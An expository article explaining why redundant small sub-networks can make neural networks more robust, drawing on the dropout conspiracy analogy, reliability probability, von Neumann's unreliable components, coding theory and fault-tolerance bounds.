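# Why many small redundant sub-networks can be more robust than one large interdependent structure in neural networks

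## The conspiracy argument and what it claims about neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting the connections among many simple computing elements. These elements can depend on one another so closely that the network works only when all of them work. They can also form many small groups, several of which can do the same job. The best-known argument that the small groups are more robust comes from the inventors of dropout, a training method that leaves out randomly chosen elements for each training example.

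Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compared the elements of a network to conspirators. They wrote that ten conspiracies of five people are probably a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy of fifty in which nobody can make a mistake. They acknowledged that a big conspiracy can work well if conditions stay the same and its members have plenty of time to rehearse, but when conditions change, "the smaller the conspiracy the greater its chance of still working". Similarly, they argued, complex dependencies among a network's elements may work well on the examples it learned from, but on new examples they are far more likely to fail than several simpler dependencies with the same effect.

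The comparison is older than the paper. In a Reddit question-and-answer session of August 2016, reproduced in the Korean blog post *제프리 힌튼* (2016), Geoffrey Hinton traced it to a visit to his bank in about 2004. The tellers kept changing, and he guessed that the bank moved them around because fraud would require employees to cooperate. He reasoned that removing a different random set of neurons on each example would prevent conspiracies in a network too. In the 2014 passage, by contrast, a successful conspiracy stands for a successful network. Hinton's first trial, which he called sloppy, worked no better than the usual practice of keeping weights small, and he dropped the idea until a 2011 talk on the role of sex in evolution prompted him to return to it.

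### Units, weights and co-adaptation

A unit is one artificial neuron. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the hidden layers do most of the computation, and the output layer gives the answer. A sub-network is a subset of the units and connections that can carry out a task, or part of one, by itself.

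Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, the training data. Experimenters then measure its errors on test data that they held back from training. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A network that does much better on the training data than on the test data has overfitted. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) explained why this happens in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit a small training set almost perfectly, but nearly all of them do worse on test data because training has tuned the units to work together only on the training examples.

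Co-adaptation is the state in which a unit is useful only when particular other units are present and behave as they did in training. Suppose a network has to tell a handwritten 7 from a 1, and classifies an image as a 7 when its score exceeds 0.5. Unit A measures the bar at the top of the 7 but mistakenly adds the thickness of the pen stroke. Unit B measures only the thickness, and the network subtracts B from A. A 7 in thin pen scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 and a 1 in thick pen scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so both are classified correctly. Unit B helps tell the digits apart only by correcting A. Without B, the thick 1 scores 0.9 and is misclassified as a 7. The pair can also fail with both units present. If the test digits were written in felt-tip pen, and B outputs 0.3 for a stroke whose true thickness is 0.9, the same 1 scores 0.6 and is misclassified again.

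Three units could replace the pair, one detecting the top bar, one the corner at its right end and one the width of the figure, with each contributing a third of the score. A 7 would still score 0.67 if any one of them were missing. Redundancy means that more than one part can do the same job, so the network can lose one and still work.

Ordinary training has no built-in preference for the three units over the pair. Srivastava and colleagues explained that training changes each weight to reduce the error given what all the other units are doing, so one unit may change to fix another's mistakes. To look for this co-adaptation, they trained two autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input) on MNIST, each with 256 hidden units, one with dropout and one without. Judging by eye, they found that single units in the dropout network picked out edges, strokes and spots, while those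 in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful. Both networks reproduced the test images about equally well, so the co-adaptation they saw did no visible harm to that task, although they thought that breaking it up was probably the main reason for dropout's lower errors elsewhere.

Later measurements give that view some support. *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (2020) measured co-adaptation in shallow networks and found that stronger dropout was associated with less co-adaptation and a smaller gap between training and test performance. Training without dropout also tended towards less co-adapted networks, and came closer to dropout in this respect as the networks grew wider. But wider networks had larger gaps, so co-adaptation alone does not determine how well a network predicts. *Curriculum Dropout* (2017) argued that co-adaptation early in training is a useful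 form of self-organisation, and that the excess that leads to overfitting appears only later.

### Surviving losses and predicting well

Robustness is how little performance falls under a stated perturbation, which is a change imposed on the network or its input. The conspiracy passage involves two perturbations. The fifty people who must all play their parts illustrate the danger of missing parts. The changing conditions, and the novel test data at the end of the passage, concern unfamiliar situations in which every part may be present. Small groups cope better with missing parts largely for reasons of probability. It does not follow that they also predict better on new data, because a part can be present but wrong. For example, if ten groups all plan around the same guard's timetable, each can do without the other nine, but all ten fail on the day the timetable changes.

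Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained networks that withstood the loss of units but had learned nothing that could help with a new image. They randomly shuffled the labels of the MNIST images, so that a network could only memorise them, and trained with dropout that removed 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the units. They then silenced more and more units in the trained networks. Accuracy on the memorised images hardly fell until the silenced fraction exceeded the fraction dropped in training, and soon after that it fell steeply. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network could achieve this robustness by copying the information in one unit to a few others, making just enough copies to withstand the dropout.

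Experiments give mixed evidence on whether training with missing units improves prediction. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) removed units at random, as dropout does, but changed the goal of training. Dropout trains each randomly chosen sub-network to give the right answer by itself, whereas their variant rewarded the combined answer of all the sub-networks, while still updating one at a time. Across 50 matched settings, the variant did little better on average than training with no units removed. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014) penalised the network whenever disturbing some units changed the activity of others. This penalty reproduced dropout's benefits, and the paper presents this as evidence against the view that robustness to noise plays only a minor part. The two results are compatible if the noise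 matters less than what the network is trained to do under it. Rewarding only the combined answer lets sub-networks make up for each other's mistakes.

In ordinary networks, good prediction on new data and tolerance of losing units do tend to occur together. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the five that predicted best on new images also tolerated the removal of units better than the five that predicted worst. In a further 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between tolerance of removal and test accuracy was 0.914. They argued that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than finding a pattern does, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter in a network that memorises. If so, good prediction and tolerance of losses both come from finding patterns instead of memorising,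 and adding spare parts to a network that has memorised its data would not improve its predictions.

A network can also tolerate losses without having independent units. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, analysed a simple task in which the output should be 0 when all the inputs are 0, and 1 when all are 1. If a network adds up the inputs, the sum fluctuates when half of them are dropped at random. A better network has a block of hidden units in a fixed order, each of which responds only if its own input is on and all the earlier inputs are off. This requires negative weights. When the inputs are all 1, exactly one unit in the block responds as long as any input survives. With 64 inputs and a wide enough hidden layer, the average squared error under dropout falls towards 2⁻⁶⁵, whereas no network without negative weights can get below 1/2304.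 Dropout therefore favours units that are of little use individually, which Helmbold and Long called arguably a form of co-adaptation.

### Four perturbations

Four perturbations need separate treatment. The first is lost parts, where some units are absent or silent. Experimenters usually impose this loss by ablation, fixing a unit's output at a constant. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average output did more damage than fixing them at zero. The second is noise, where every unit is present but its output carries a random error.

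Unfamiliar data changes a network's input but leaves the network intact. The data may be new examples from the same source as the training data, or examples from a source that has changed. The conspiracy passage is about changing conditions, but most of the benchmarks in the 2014 paper test the first, milder case, with training and test examples from one collection. Srivastava and colleagues explained that a network with limited training data learns accidental patterns that are absent even from test data of the same origin. In terms of their concession about large conspiracies, conditions are stable but there has been too little rehearsal. Some of their results fit this reading. On a collection of more than 400,000 news articles, half of it used for training, dropout lowered the error only from 31.05 to 29.62 per cent, and they suggested that overfitting was not a serious problem with so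 much data. On subsets of MNIST, dropout gave no benefit with 500 or fewer examples, which the network could memorise despite dropout. It helped with larger subsets, but the benefit shrank once examples were plentiful. These experiments mainly test the effect of scarce data and give little evidence about changing conditions.

In a deliberate attack, somebody disables selected units or alters the input in the way that does the most harm. The 2014 paper distinguishes dropout, which omits units at random, from earlier work in which an adversary picks the units to remove, up to a fixed number. In the conspiracy analogy, an informed opponent can stop ten conspiracies of five people with ten arrests, one in each group. Ten random arrests among the fifty people would hit all ten groups about once in a thousand tries.

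### Why copies are a poor answer

In the paragraph just before the conspiracy passage, Srivastava and colleagues rejected the simplest protection against missing parts, which is to have several of each. They wrote that many copies of each hidden unit might protect a network against dropout, but that this is a poor solution for the same reason that replica codes are a poor way to deal with a noisy channel.

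A noisy channel is anything that sometimes garbles the data passing through it. *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (MacKay) uses the example of a disk drive that occasionally flips a bit. A replica code stores every bit several times and takes a majority vote. *Three Concepts* (Myllymäki and Tirri, 2005) gives figures for drives that flip one bit in ten. Three drives reduce the error rate to about 3 per cent, and 60 reduce it to one in 10¹⁵. A theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shows that a better code can achieve the same reliability with two drives.

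Copies use up units in a network in the same way. If half the units are removed at random, a detector needs ten copies to reduce the chance of losing them all to about one in a thousand, so a layer of 1,000 units can hold only 100 different detectors. Copies also share the same errors. Unit A responds to a thick pen stroke as if it were the bar of a 7, and ten copies of it would all do the same.

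The comparison with codes does not quite favour small groups. Codes that come near Shannon's limit typically compute each stored bit from many bits of the message, which supports spreading information over different parts but hardly supports keeping those parts independent. Ten conspiracies with identical plans are also copies, on a larger scale. Hinton and colleagues were more careful in 2012, when they wrote of achieving one function in several alternative ways, each with few co-adapted parts and each perhaps less than optimal. Which kind of redundancy helps depends partly on how often a single small group succeeds on its own.

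## The probability calculation: ten groups of five against one group of fifty

Suppose each person in the conspiracy comparison plays their part with probability p, independently of the others. A plot that needs all its members is what engineers call a series system. Its members' probabilities multiply, so it succeeds with probability p⁵⁰ if it has fifty members and p⁵ if it has five. Ten five-person plots, any one of which is enough, form a parallel system, which fails only if all ten fail. Each small plot fails with probability 1 − p⁵, so all ten fail with probability (1 − p⁵)¹⁰, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p⁵)¹⁰.

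If p is 0.9, the plot of fifty succeeds with probability of about 0.005. One plot of five succeeds with probability 0.59, and at least one of the ten succeeds with probability 0.9999. If p is 0.5, the large plot's probability of success is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability that at least one small plot succeeds is about 0.27. The first probability can never exceed the second, even if people's failures are linked, because whenever all fifty people play their parts, all ten small plots succeed too.

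The same formula favours groups even smaller than five. At p = 0.5, the chance of at least one success is 0.005 for five groups of ten, 0.27 for ten groups of five, 0.9992 for twenty-five pairs, and almost 1 for fifty people acting alone. But the formula assumes that a group of the chosen size can do the job. Five people may be able to rob a bank that one person can't, and a handful of units may recognise a digit that a single unit can't. How small the groups should be therefore depends on the task.

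### When one small success is not enough

A network usually combines the outputs of its parts, so one correct sub-network out of ten may not be enough. If at least six of the ten groups must succeed, the chance of success at p = 0.9 falls from 0.9999 to about 0.61. If all ten must succeed, it falls to 0.005, because ten groups that are all necessary are equivalent to one group of fifty.

If a majority of groups must succeed, adding groups raises the chance of success only when each group succeeds more than half the time, which for groups of five means p must exceed 0.87. At p = 0.9, the probability that a majority of a hundred groups succeeds is about 0.96. At p = 0.8, a single group succeeds with probability 0.33, but the probability that at least six out of ten succeed is only 0.07, and adding more groups would lower it further. Whether redundancy helps can therefore depend on how the network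 combines its parts. Averaging predictions needs a different calculation, because small errors can partly cancel.

A small plot may also achieve less than the large one. Suppose a successful small plot has a fraction v of the large plot's effect, and further successes add nothing to the first. At p = 0.999, the large plot succeeds with probability 0.951 and at least one small plot is practically certain to succeed, so the large plot has the higher expected effect if v is below about 0.95. If a small plot does half as much as the large one, the large plot is better when p is above 0.986; if it does a tenth as much, the threshold is 0.955. This agrees with the 2014 paper's concession that a big conspiracy can work well when its members have had time to rehearse, if rehearsal is what brings p close to 1.

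If the effects of the small plots add up, the large plot loses most of this advantage. At p = 0.999, the ten small plots have a combined expected effect of 9.95v, so the large plot has a greater expected effect only if v is below about 0.096. The choice between one large structure and several small ones then depends mostly on whether ten partial results are worth more than one complete result.

### Shared causes of failure

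The figure of 0.9999 assumes that the groups fail independently. Suppose that one event, such as a police raid on the whole town, stops everybody 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of n groups succeeds is then 0.95 × [1 − (1 − p⁵)ⁿ], and no number of groups can raise it above 0.95. Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for one event or flaw that disables several redundant parts together. With ten groups at p = 0.9, independent failures stop all of them about once in 7,500 attempts, whereas a raid stops them once in 20. Adding an eleventh group would therefore help very little, and making raids rarer would help far more.

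Shared causes of failure are common in engineering. *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level* (Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu, 2026) mentions stress, temperature and voltage as shocks that can affect many components at once, and notes that much of the earlier theory assumed component lifetimes were independent. Trained networks can also share errors, for example because they learned from the same data.

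Linked failures can help the large plot, though. In the extreme case, all fifty people turn up together with probability 0.9 and otherwise nobody does. Each person is as reliable as before, but the plot of fifty now succeeds with probability 0.9, which is also the chance that at least one of the ten small plots succeeds. The large plot did badly in the original calculation because any one of fifty separate accidents could ruin it. Ideally, the members of a group would fail together and different groups would fail independently. If each group of five turned up as a block with probability 0.9, all ten would fail only once in ten billion attempts.

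### Stand-ins instead of separate teams

Even when failures are independent, fifty people are more reliable if they can stand in for one another than if they are split into ten closed teams. Suppose that the job has five roles, such as driver, lookout and safe-breaker, and that ten people can fill each role. A closed team without its lookout fails, even if another team has one to spare. If people can switch teams, the job fails only when all ten people for some role are missing. If each person turns up with probability p, a role is covered with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, and all five are covered with probability (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)⁵. At p = 0.5 this is about 0.995, against 0.27 for the closed teams. Switching allows 10⁵, or 100,000, possible line-ups, including the original ten.

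The table compares the arrangements when everyone fails independently.

| Chance that each person plays their part | One plot of fifty | Ten plots of five, one must succeed | Ten plots of five, six must succeed | Five roles, ten stand-ins for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.27 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.995 |
| 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.07 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.9999 | 0.61 | over 0.9999 |
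| 0.99 | 0.605 | over 0.9999 | 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

The advantage of stand-ins is an instance of a general theorem by Barlow and Proschan, which Griffith states formally. Write the states of a system's components as a list x, with 1 for a working component and 0 for a failed one, and let φ(x) be 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't. Let y be the states of a full set of spares, and let x ∨ y take the larger of the two values in each position. Then

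φ(x ∨ y) ≥ φ(x) ∨ φ(y).

On the left, each component has its own spare, while on the right the spares form a complete second system. By the theorem, the first arrangement is at least as good as the second.

The theorem requires the system to be coherent, meaning that replacing a failed component with a working one never makes a working system fail, and that each component makes a difference in at least one situation. The proof needs only the first condition. The list x ∨ y has a working component wherever x or y has one, so if the system works under x or under y, it also works under x ∨ y. Because this is true for every pair of lists, the theorem holds even when failures are linked, as long as the arrangement itself doesn't change which parts fail.

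Kuiti, Hazra and Finkelstein (2017), in *On Component Redundancy Versus System Redundancy for a k-out-of-n System*, describe the classical result for active redundancy, in which the spares run from the start. At any given time, a system with spares for each component is at least as likely to be still working as one with a spare copy of the whole system. They also show that the two arrangements are equally good if the system needs only one working component, because it is then already a parallel system.

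The result does not hold for every measure of reliability. One such measure is the failure rate, which is a system's chance of failing in the next moment, given that it has survived so far. *Optimal allocation of active spares in series systems* reports Boland and El-Neweihi's finding that spares for each component need not be better by this measure if the lifetimes of the spares and the originals follow different distributions.

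Neural networks can break the first condition of coherence, that restoring a working part never makes a working system fail. One example is the pair of units that distinguished a 7 from a 1 by measuring the top bar and subtracting the thickness of the pen stroke. If both units are missing, a 1 in thick pen scores 0 and the network classifies it correctly. Restoring only unit A, which responds to thickness as well as to the bar, raises the score to 0.9, and the network misclassifies the 1 as a 7. The theorem therefore applies to a network only to the extent that adding a working unit does no harm, which is doubtful for co-adapted units.

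Stand-ins also have to work with people they haven't rehearsed with. Suppose the resulting misunderstandings ruin the whole plan with some fixed probability. At p = 0.5, closed teams are the better choice only if that probability exceeds about 0.73. At p = 0.9, closed teams are already so reliable that they are better if it exceeds about one in 7,500. Mixing also takes more connections. If each role hands over to the next, ten closed teams need 40 links and the mixed arrangement needs 400. In many neural networks, every unit in one layer already feeds every unit in the next, so the links exist, but training still has to produce units that are useful in many different combinations.

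### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

A faulty part, unlike an absent conspirator, can give a wrong answer instead of doing nothing. If there is no way to tell which answers are wrong, one correct part in ten is little help. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) examines how to build a dependable machine from such parts. Von Neumann called them organs. They are simple switches that represent relays or idealised neurons, and each gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else.

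He first calculated how errors accumulate when a yes-or-no signal passes through s organs in a row, each of which should repeat it. If each organ errs independently with probability ε, the signal is still right at the end with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. With ε = 0.005, this is 0.68 after 100 organs and 0.50002 after 1,000, hardly better than tossing a coin.

Three copies and a vote can counter this. Three identical machines do the same work, and a further organ, the majority organ, outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. If each machine is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voter may also malfunction. The final answer is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails, so the new error is

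η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the error falls to 0.037. Feeding the outputs of three such voters into another voter reduces it to 0.014. Repeating this reduces it to 0.0106, and with further repetition it settles at about 0.0103. The formula holds only if the three errors are independent and the three lines should all carry the same signal. Otherwise, von Neumann could guarantee only that the error is at most ε + 3η, a bound that grows at every step.

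Voting works only if the voters are good enough. Von Neumann looked for an error level that the vote leaves unchanged, by setting η* equal to η. Apart from η = ½ and a mirror-image solution above it, the answer is

η₀ = ½[1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))],

which is roughly ε + 3ε² when ε is small. The expression under the root is positive only if ε is less than 1/6. Below this threshold, repeated voting brings any starting error under ½ towards η₀. At or above the threshold, repeated voting makes the answer drift towards a coin toss. With ε = 0.2, for example, an initial error of 0.1 rises to 0.22 after one vote, 0.27 after two and 0.31 after three.

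Von Neumann called this argument heuristic because a designer can't arrange for every organ in an arbitrary machine to receive three independent versions of one signal. His rigorous construction needs ε below 0.0073. The number of organs also roughly triples with each step added to the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would take about 3¹⁶⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁶, organs, so he concluded that the method was impractical.

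Adding copies also can't push the machine's error below ε, because its answer comes from one final organ that is wrong with probability ε however good its inputs are. In the example above, that minimum is 0.01. Ten conspiracies would have the same problem if they all relied on one getaway driver.

Von Neumann removed this limit by not relying on a single last organ to produce the answer. He replaced each line with a bundle of N lines that should all carry the same signal, and each organ with N organs working in parallel. He also chose a margin Δ. A bundle means yes if at least a fraction 1 − Δ of its lines are on, and no if at most a fraction Δ are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The final answer is also a bundle, so a few bad organs can't make it wrong. The limit would return if one unreliable part had to read that bundle and report the result.

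Bundles alone don't stop errors from accumulating. Suppose five majority organs each take one line from each of three five-line bundles. Two of the bundles should signal yes but have only four lines on, and the third should signal no and has none on. If the wrong lines in the first two bundles go to different organs, two of the five outputs are wrong. Von Neumann therefore followed each working stage with a restoring stage, which shuffles the lines and sends them in threes to majority organs. This pushes a clear majority closer to unanimity. If a fraction α of the lines are on beforehand, about 3α² − 2α³ are on afterwards, as long as the organs work. A bundle with 90 per cent of its lines on goes to 97 per cent and then to 99.8 per cent. The shuffling matters because lines from the same organ share its errors, and a majority organ that receives three such lines can't correct them.

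In von Neumann's model, reliability depends heavily on where the voting takes place. With 3,000 organs that each fail with probability ε = 0.005, one signal can pass through 1,000 stages of three. If the organs form three separate chains with a perfect vote at the end, each chain is right with probability 0.50002, and the vote is hardly better. It would take about 900 million such chains for the majority to be right nine times in ten. If every organ instead reads all three lines from the previous stage and outputs their majority, the majority flips only when two or three organs fail in the same stage. This happens with probability 0.000075 per stage, so the majority is right with probability 0.93 after 1,000 stages. Both arrangements use the same number of equally unreliable organs. As with the stand-ins, redundancy within the process helps far more than a vote at the end, and it requires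 the copies to be connected.

Making the error very small takes much larger bundles. For his detailed figures, von Neumann switched to organs that turn off only when both inputs are on, now called NAND gates. The best margin was Δ = 0.07. Each organ's chance of malfunctioning, ε, had to be below 0.0107, because above that no bundle size could make bundle malfunctions arbitrarily rare. With ε = 0.005, the chance that a bundle operation malfunctions is about 0.03 for 1,000 lines, 4 × 10⁻⁶ for 5,000 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000.

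Von Neumann applied these figures to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of about 14,000 lines. For the human nervous system, he assumed 10¹³ basic organs, each acting ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years. This gave 28,000 lines, or 23,000 if the 10¹³ organs already include the redundant copies. The bundle sizes are similar despite the very different requirements because the error probability falls roughly exponentially as the bundle grows. He took about 20,000 lines as typical. Redundancy multiplies the number of organs by three times the bundle size, since each operation needs one working stage and two restoring stages. He considered this impractical for the technology of his time but not necessarily unreasonable for the tiny components of a nervous system.

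PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study for a program that analyses probabilistic systems, reports that later researchers raised the tolerable failure rate for NAND gates from 0.0107 to 0.08856, if the gates fail independently. It also cites a 1977 result that redundancy which grows with the logarithm of the size of the computation is enough for every yes-or-no function, and that some functions need at least that much.

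All these results assume that organs malfunction independently, and von Neumann called his constant, independent malfunction probability ε unrealistic. A real organ's failure rate may change with its inputs, its history and its surroundings. If a voltage surge makes most of a bundle fail at once, 20,000 lines are no better than one. Shared causes limit reliability here, as they do for the conspirators.

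### Why repetition is wasteful

Von Neumann's bundles are a form of repetition, because every line in a bundle carries the same signal. For storing or sending data, information theory gives an exact measure of how wasteful this is. The rate of a code is the number of message bits it delivers for each bit sent, so a code that sends every bit N times has a rate of 1/N. Over a channel that flips each bit with probability f, a majority vote among an odd number N of copies is wrong if more than half of them flip. MacKay gives the probability as

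Σ C(N, n) fⁿ(1 − f)ᴺ⁻ⁿ,

where the sum runs from n = (N + 1)/2 to N, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose which n copies flip. With f = 0.1, each further pair of copies eventually multiplies the error by about 0.36. The error never reaches zero, so anyone who wants to bring it as close to zero as they like has to keep adding copies, and the rate falls towards zero.

Copying bits is wasteful because each copy can protect only one bit. If the channel flips a different bit, the copy doesn't help, just as a spare driver in one closed team can't help another team. Better codes add check bits that each protect several message bits. Gresham College's *Error Control Coding* (2022) gives a simple example with disk drives. Two drives hold data, and a third holds their sum, added bit by bit so that 1 + 1 = 0. If the first drive holds 00101010 and the second 10100110, the third holds 10001100.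 If either data drive breaks, subtracting the surviving drive's data from the sum recovers the lost data. Three drives are therefore enough to protect the data against the loss of any one drive, whereas copying each data drive would take four.

The repair works because it is usually obvious which drive has broken. If a drive silently returned wrong bits, the sum would reveal an error but not its location. *Introduction to Information Theory* (MacKay, 2003) explains the Hamming code, which can locate a silent error by adding three check bits to every four message bits. The first check covers message bits 1, 2 and 3, the second covers 2, 3 and 4, and the third covers 1, 3 and 4. If only one bit has flipped and only the first two checks fail, the flipped bit must be message bit 2. Flipping any one of the seven bits produces a different pattern of failed checks, so the receiver can correct any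 single flip.

When each bit flips with probability f = 0.1, two or more of the Hamming code's seven bits flip in 15 per cent of blocks, and the correction then fails. Sending the same four bits three times each takes twelve bits, and at least one of the four comes out wrong 11 per cent of the time. The Hamming code is therefore fairly close to triple repetition in reliability and uses little more than half as many bits.

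Shannon's theorem sets the limit for all such codes. A channel that flips bits with probability f has a capacity of

C = 1 − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)).

For f = 0.1, Myllymäki and Tirri calculate a capacity of about 0.53 message bits per bit sent. At any rate below the capacity, there are codes that can make the error arbitrarily small without lowering the rate. They do this by encoding longer blocks, so that the checks tie together more bits. This is why two drives can replace the 60 that repetition needs. With longer blocks, the same two drives could reach an error of 10⁻²⁴, for which repetition would need more than 60.

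These savings do not carry over directly to a neural network. Shannon's theorem allows errors in the channel but assumes that the encoder and decoder work perfectly. In a network that loses units at random, the units that check for and repair errors can also be lost, which is closer to von Neumann's problem than to Shannon's. A missing unit is also hard to tell from a silent one because both output zero. The next layer therefore usually lacks the clear sign of failure that makes the third disk drive so effective.

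## How many lost units a network can tolerate

In the calculations for conspirators and for von Neumann's organs, each part is either right or wrong. Most units in a neural network instead add a number to a sum, so losing one usually shifts the output without destroying it. The damage then depends on how much the lost units contributed to the output.

### Spreading the output over many units

Suppose a network's output is the sum

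y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where each unit's output x lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is 1/N, and silencing k units lowers the output by at most k/N. If the user can accept an error of 0.1, a network of 10 units can lose any one of them and a network of 1,000 can lose any 100. The wide network can lose more units, but only the same fraction of them.

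Width makes more difference when the losses are random. Suppose all the units should output 1, and each fails independently with probability p = 0.1. The output is 0.9 on average, however many units there are. A designer who knows the failure rate can correct this average loss by dividing the output by 0.9, but the output still varies with how many units happen to fail. The standard deviation of the corrected output is √(p(1 − p)/N)/0.9, which is 0.105 for 10 units and 0.0105 for 1,000. The corrected output is wrong by more than 0.1 in 61 per cent of cases with 10 units, and in fewer than one in 10¹⁵ cases with 1,000.

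Random failures hit active and inactive units alike, which is why the correction works, but an attacker can choose to silence only active ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 units output 1 and half output 0, so the intact output is 0.5. Random failures remove about 50 units from each half, and the corrected output typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.0075. An attacker who silences 100 active units lowers the output to 0.4, and the correction raises it only to 0.444. The error of 0.056 would be the same if the attacker silenced 100,000 units out of a million, so width helps against random losses but not against an attacker who silences a fixed fraction of the units.

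Even the protection against random losses depends on how evenly the weights are spread. In general, the standard deviation before the correction is √(p(1 − p)(w₁² + … + w_N²)), so a few large weights can account for most of it. If one of 1,000 units carries half the output and the others share the rest, the standard deviation is 0.15, the same as for four equal units. Trained networks can be far more uneven than this, and removing a single weight can disable some language models.

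Weights that cancel one another also reduce the benefit of width. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 units have a weight of +0.01 and 450 have a weight of −0.01. The weights still add up to 1, but each is ten times as large as in the even sum. Losing ten well-chosen units is now enough to reach the allowed error, and random failures cause the same typical error as in an even network of only 10 units. The pair that recognised a 7 by subtracting the thickness of the pen stroke had the same weakness on a small scale.

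The sum also gives a graded version of the conspiracy comparison for a network of 50 units that each fail with probability 0.1. If every unit adds 0.02 by itself, the network tolerates any five losses, and the typical error after correcting for the average is 0.047. If the units form ten groups of five, and each group adds 0.1 only when all its members work, the network is sure to tolerate only one loss, and the typical error is 0.26. A single group of fifty tolerates no losses and outputs nothing 99.5 per cent of the time. Small groups again do better than the large one, and separate units do better still, if the task can be divided so finely.

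All these figures assume that units fail independently. If the failures of any two units have a correlation of only 0.01, the typical error for 1,000 units rises from 0.0105 to 0.035, and adding more units cannot bring it below 0.033.

### The worst case in several layers

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved a more general version of the worst-case count. They asked how many units a trained network can lose if nobody retrains it afterwards. Let ε be the largest error the user can accept, and ε′ the largest error that the intact network makes on any input. With one hidden layer, the network can lose any set of units whose number is at most

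(ε − ε′)/w_max,

where w_max is the size of the largest weight leading to the output. The proof is short. The damaged network's error is at most the intact network's error plus whatever the lost units would have contributed, and each of them would have contributed at most w_max.

The limit of 100 lost units in 1,000 applies if the intact network makes no errors. If it already makes errors of up to 0.02, only 80 losses are safe. If its own errors use up the whole allowance, the bound doesn't guarantee that it can lose any units. A network therefore needs to be more accurate than required to tolerate losses. A network with the fewest units that can achieve the required accuracy can't lose any, because if it could, a smaller network would have been enough.

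The bound is useful because testing every case is impossible. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to remove 10 units from 1,000, and exhaustive testing would mean trying each one on every input. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also showed that the bound can't be improved in general. In the worst case, the units with the largest weights fail on an input for which they should all be fully active, and the damage adds to an error the network was already making.

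With several layers, a failure also disturbs the working units that come after it. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assumed that signals pass in one direction, and that each unit computes its output with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and is nowhere steeper than K. For the standard sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, K is 1/4. Suppose there are L hidden layers, with Nₗ units in layer l, of which fₗ fall silent. Let wₗ be the largest weight leading into layer l, and w_out the largest leading to the output. The output then changes by at most

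E = Σ fₗ Kᴸ⁻ˡ w_out Π (Nₘ − fₘ) wₘ,

where the sum covers all the hidden layers and the product covers those after layer l. The network tolerates the failures if E is smaller than ε − ε′.

When a unit goes silent, each unit in the next layer loses a signal of at most 1. The connection multiplies this error by at most wₘ, and the receiving unit multiplies it by at most K. All the working units in that layer then pass their errors on, so the error can grow by a factor of up to K × N × wₘ at each layer, where N is the number of units in the layer.

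Suppose every layer has 100 units, the weights between hidden layers are at most 0.1, the weights leading to the output are at most 0.01, and the spare accuracy is 0.055. Losing a unit in the last hidden layer adds at most 0.01 to the output error, so the network can safely lose five. This bound grows by a factor of 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5 for each layer further back. A network with two hidden layers can therefore lose two units from the first, but in a network with three, losing even one unit from the first can add 0.0625, which exceeds the spare accuracy.

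El Mhamdi and Guerraoui described this growth as exponential in depth, but the disturbance shrinks with each layer if K × N × w is below 1. If the weights between hidden layers were at most 0.01, each layer would reduce the disturbance to a quarter. They pointed out that a network with small weights and gentle slopes needs more units to produce the same output and may take longer to train.

A broken unit can also send a wrong signal instead of sending none. The bound then has an extra factor C, the largest signal that a connection can carry. Without such a limit, one faulty unit in the last hidden layer could ruin the output of any network. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, noted that a fault in an analogue circuit can hold a unit's output at the supply voltage, which can cause a much larger error than losing the unit's contribution. To limit this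 error, they used many more hidden units and capped how much each could contribute.

### Random failures in wide networks

The worst-case bound assumes that the largest weights are involved at every step and that all the errors push the output in the same direction. Random faults rarely meet both conditions. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) therefore calculates the mean and variance of the error when units stop producing output independently of one another.

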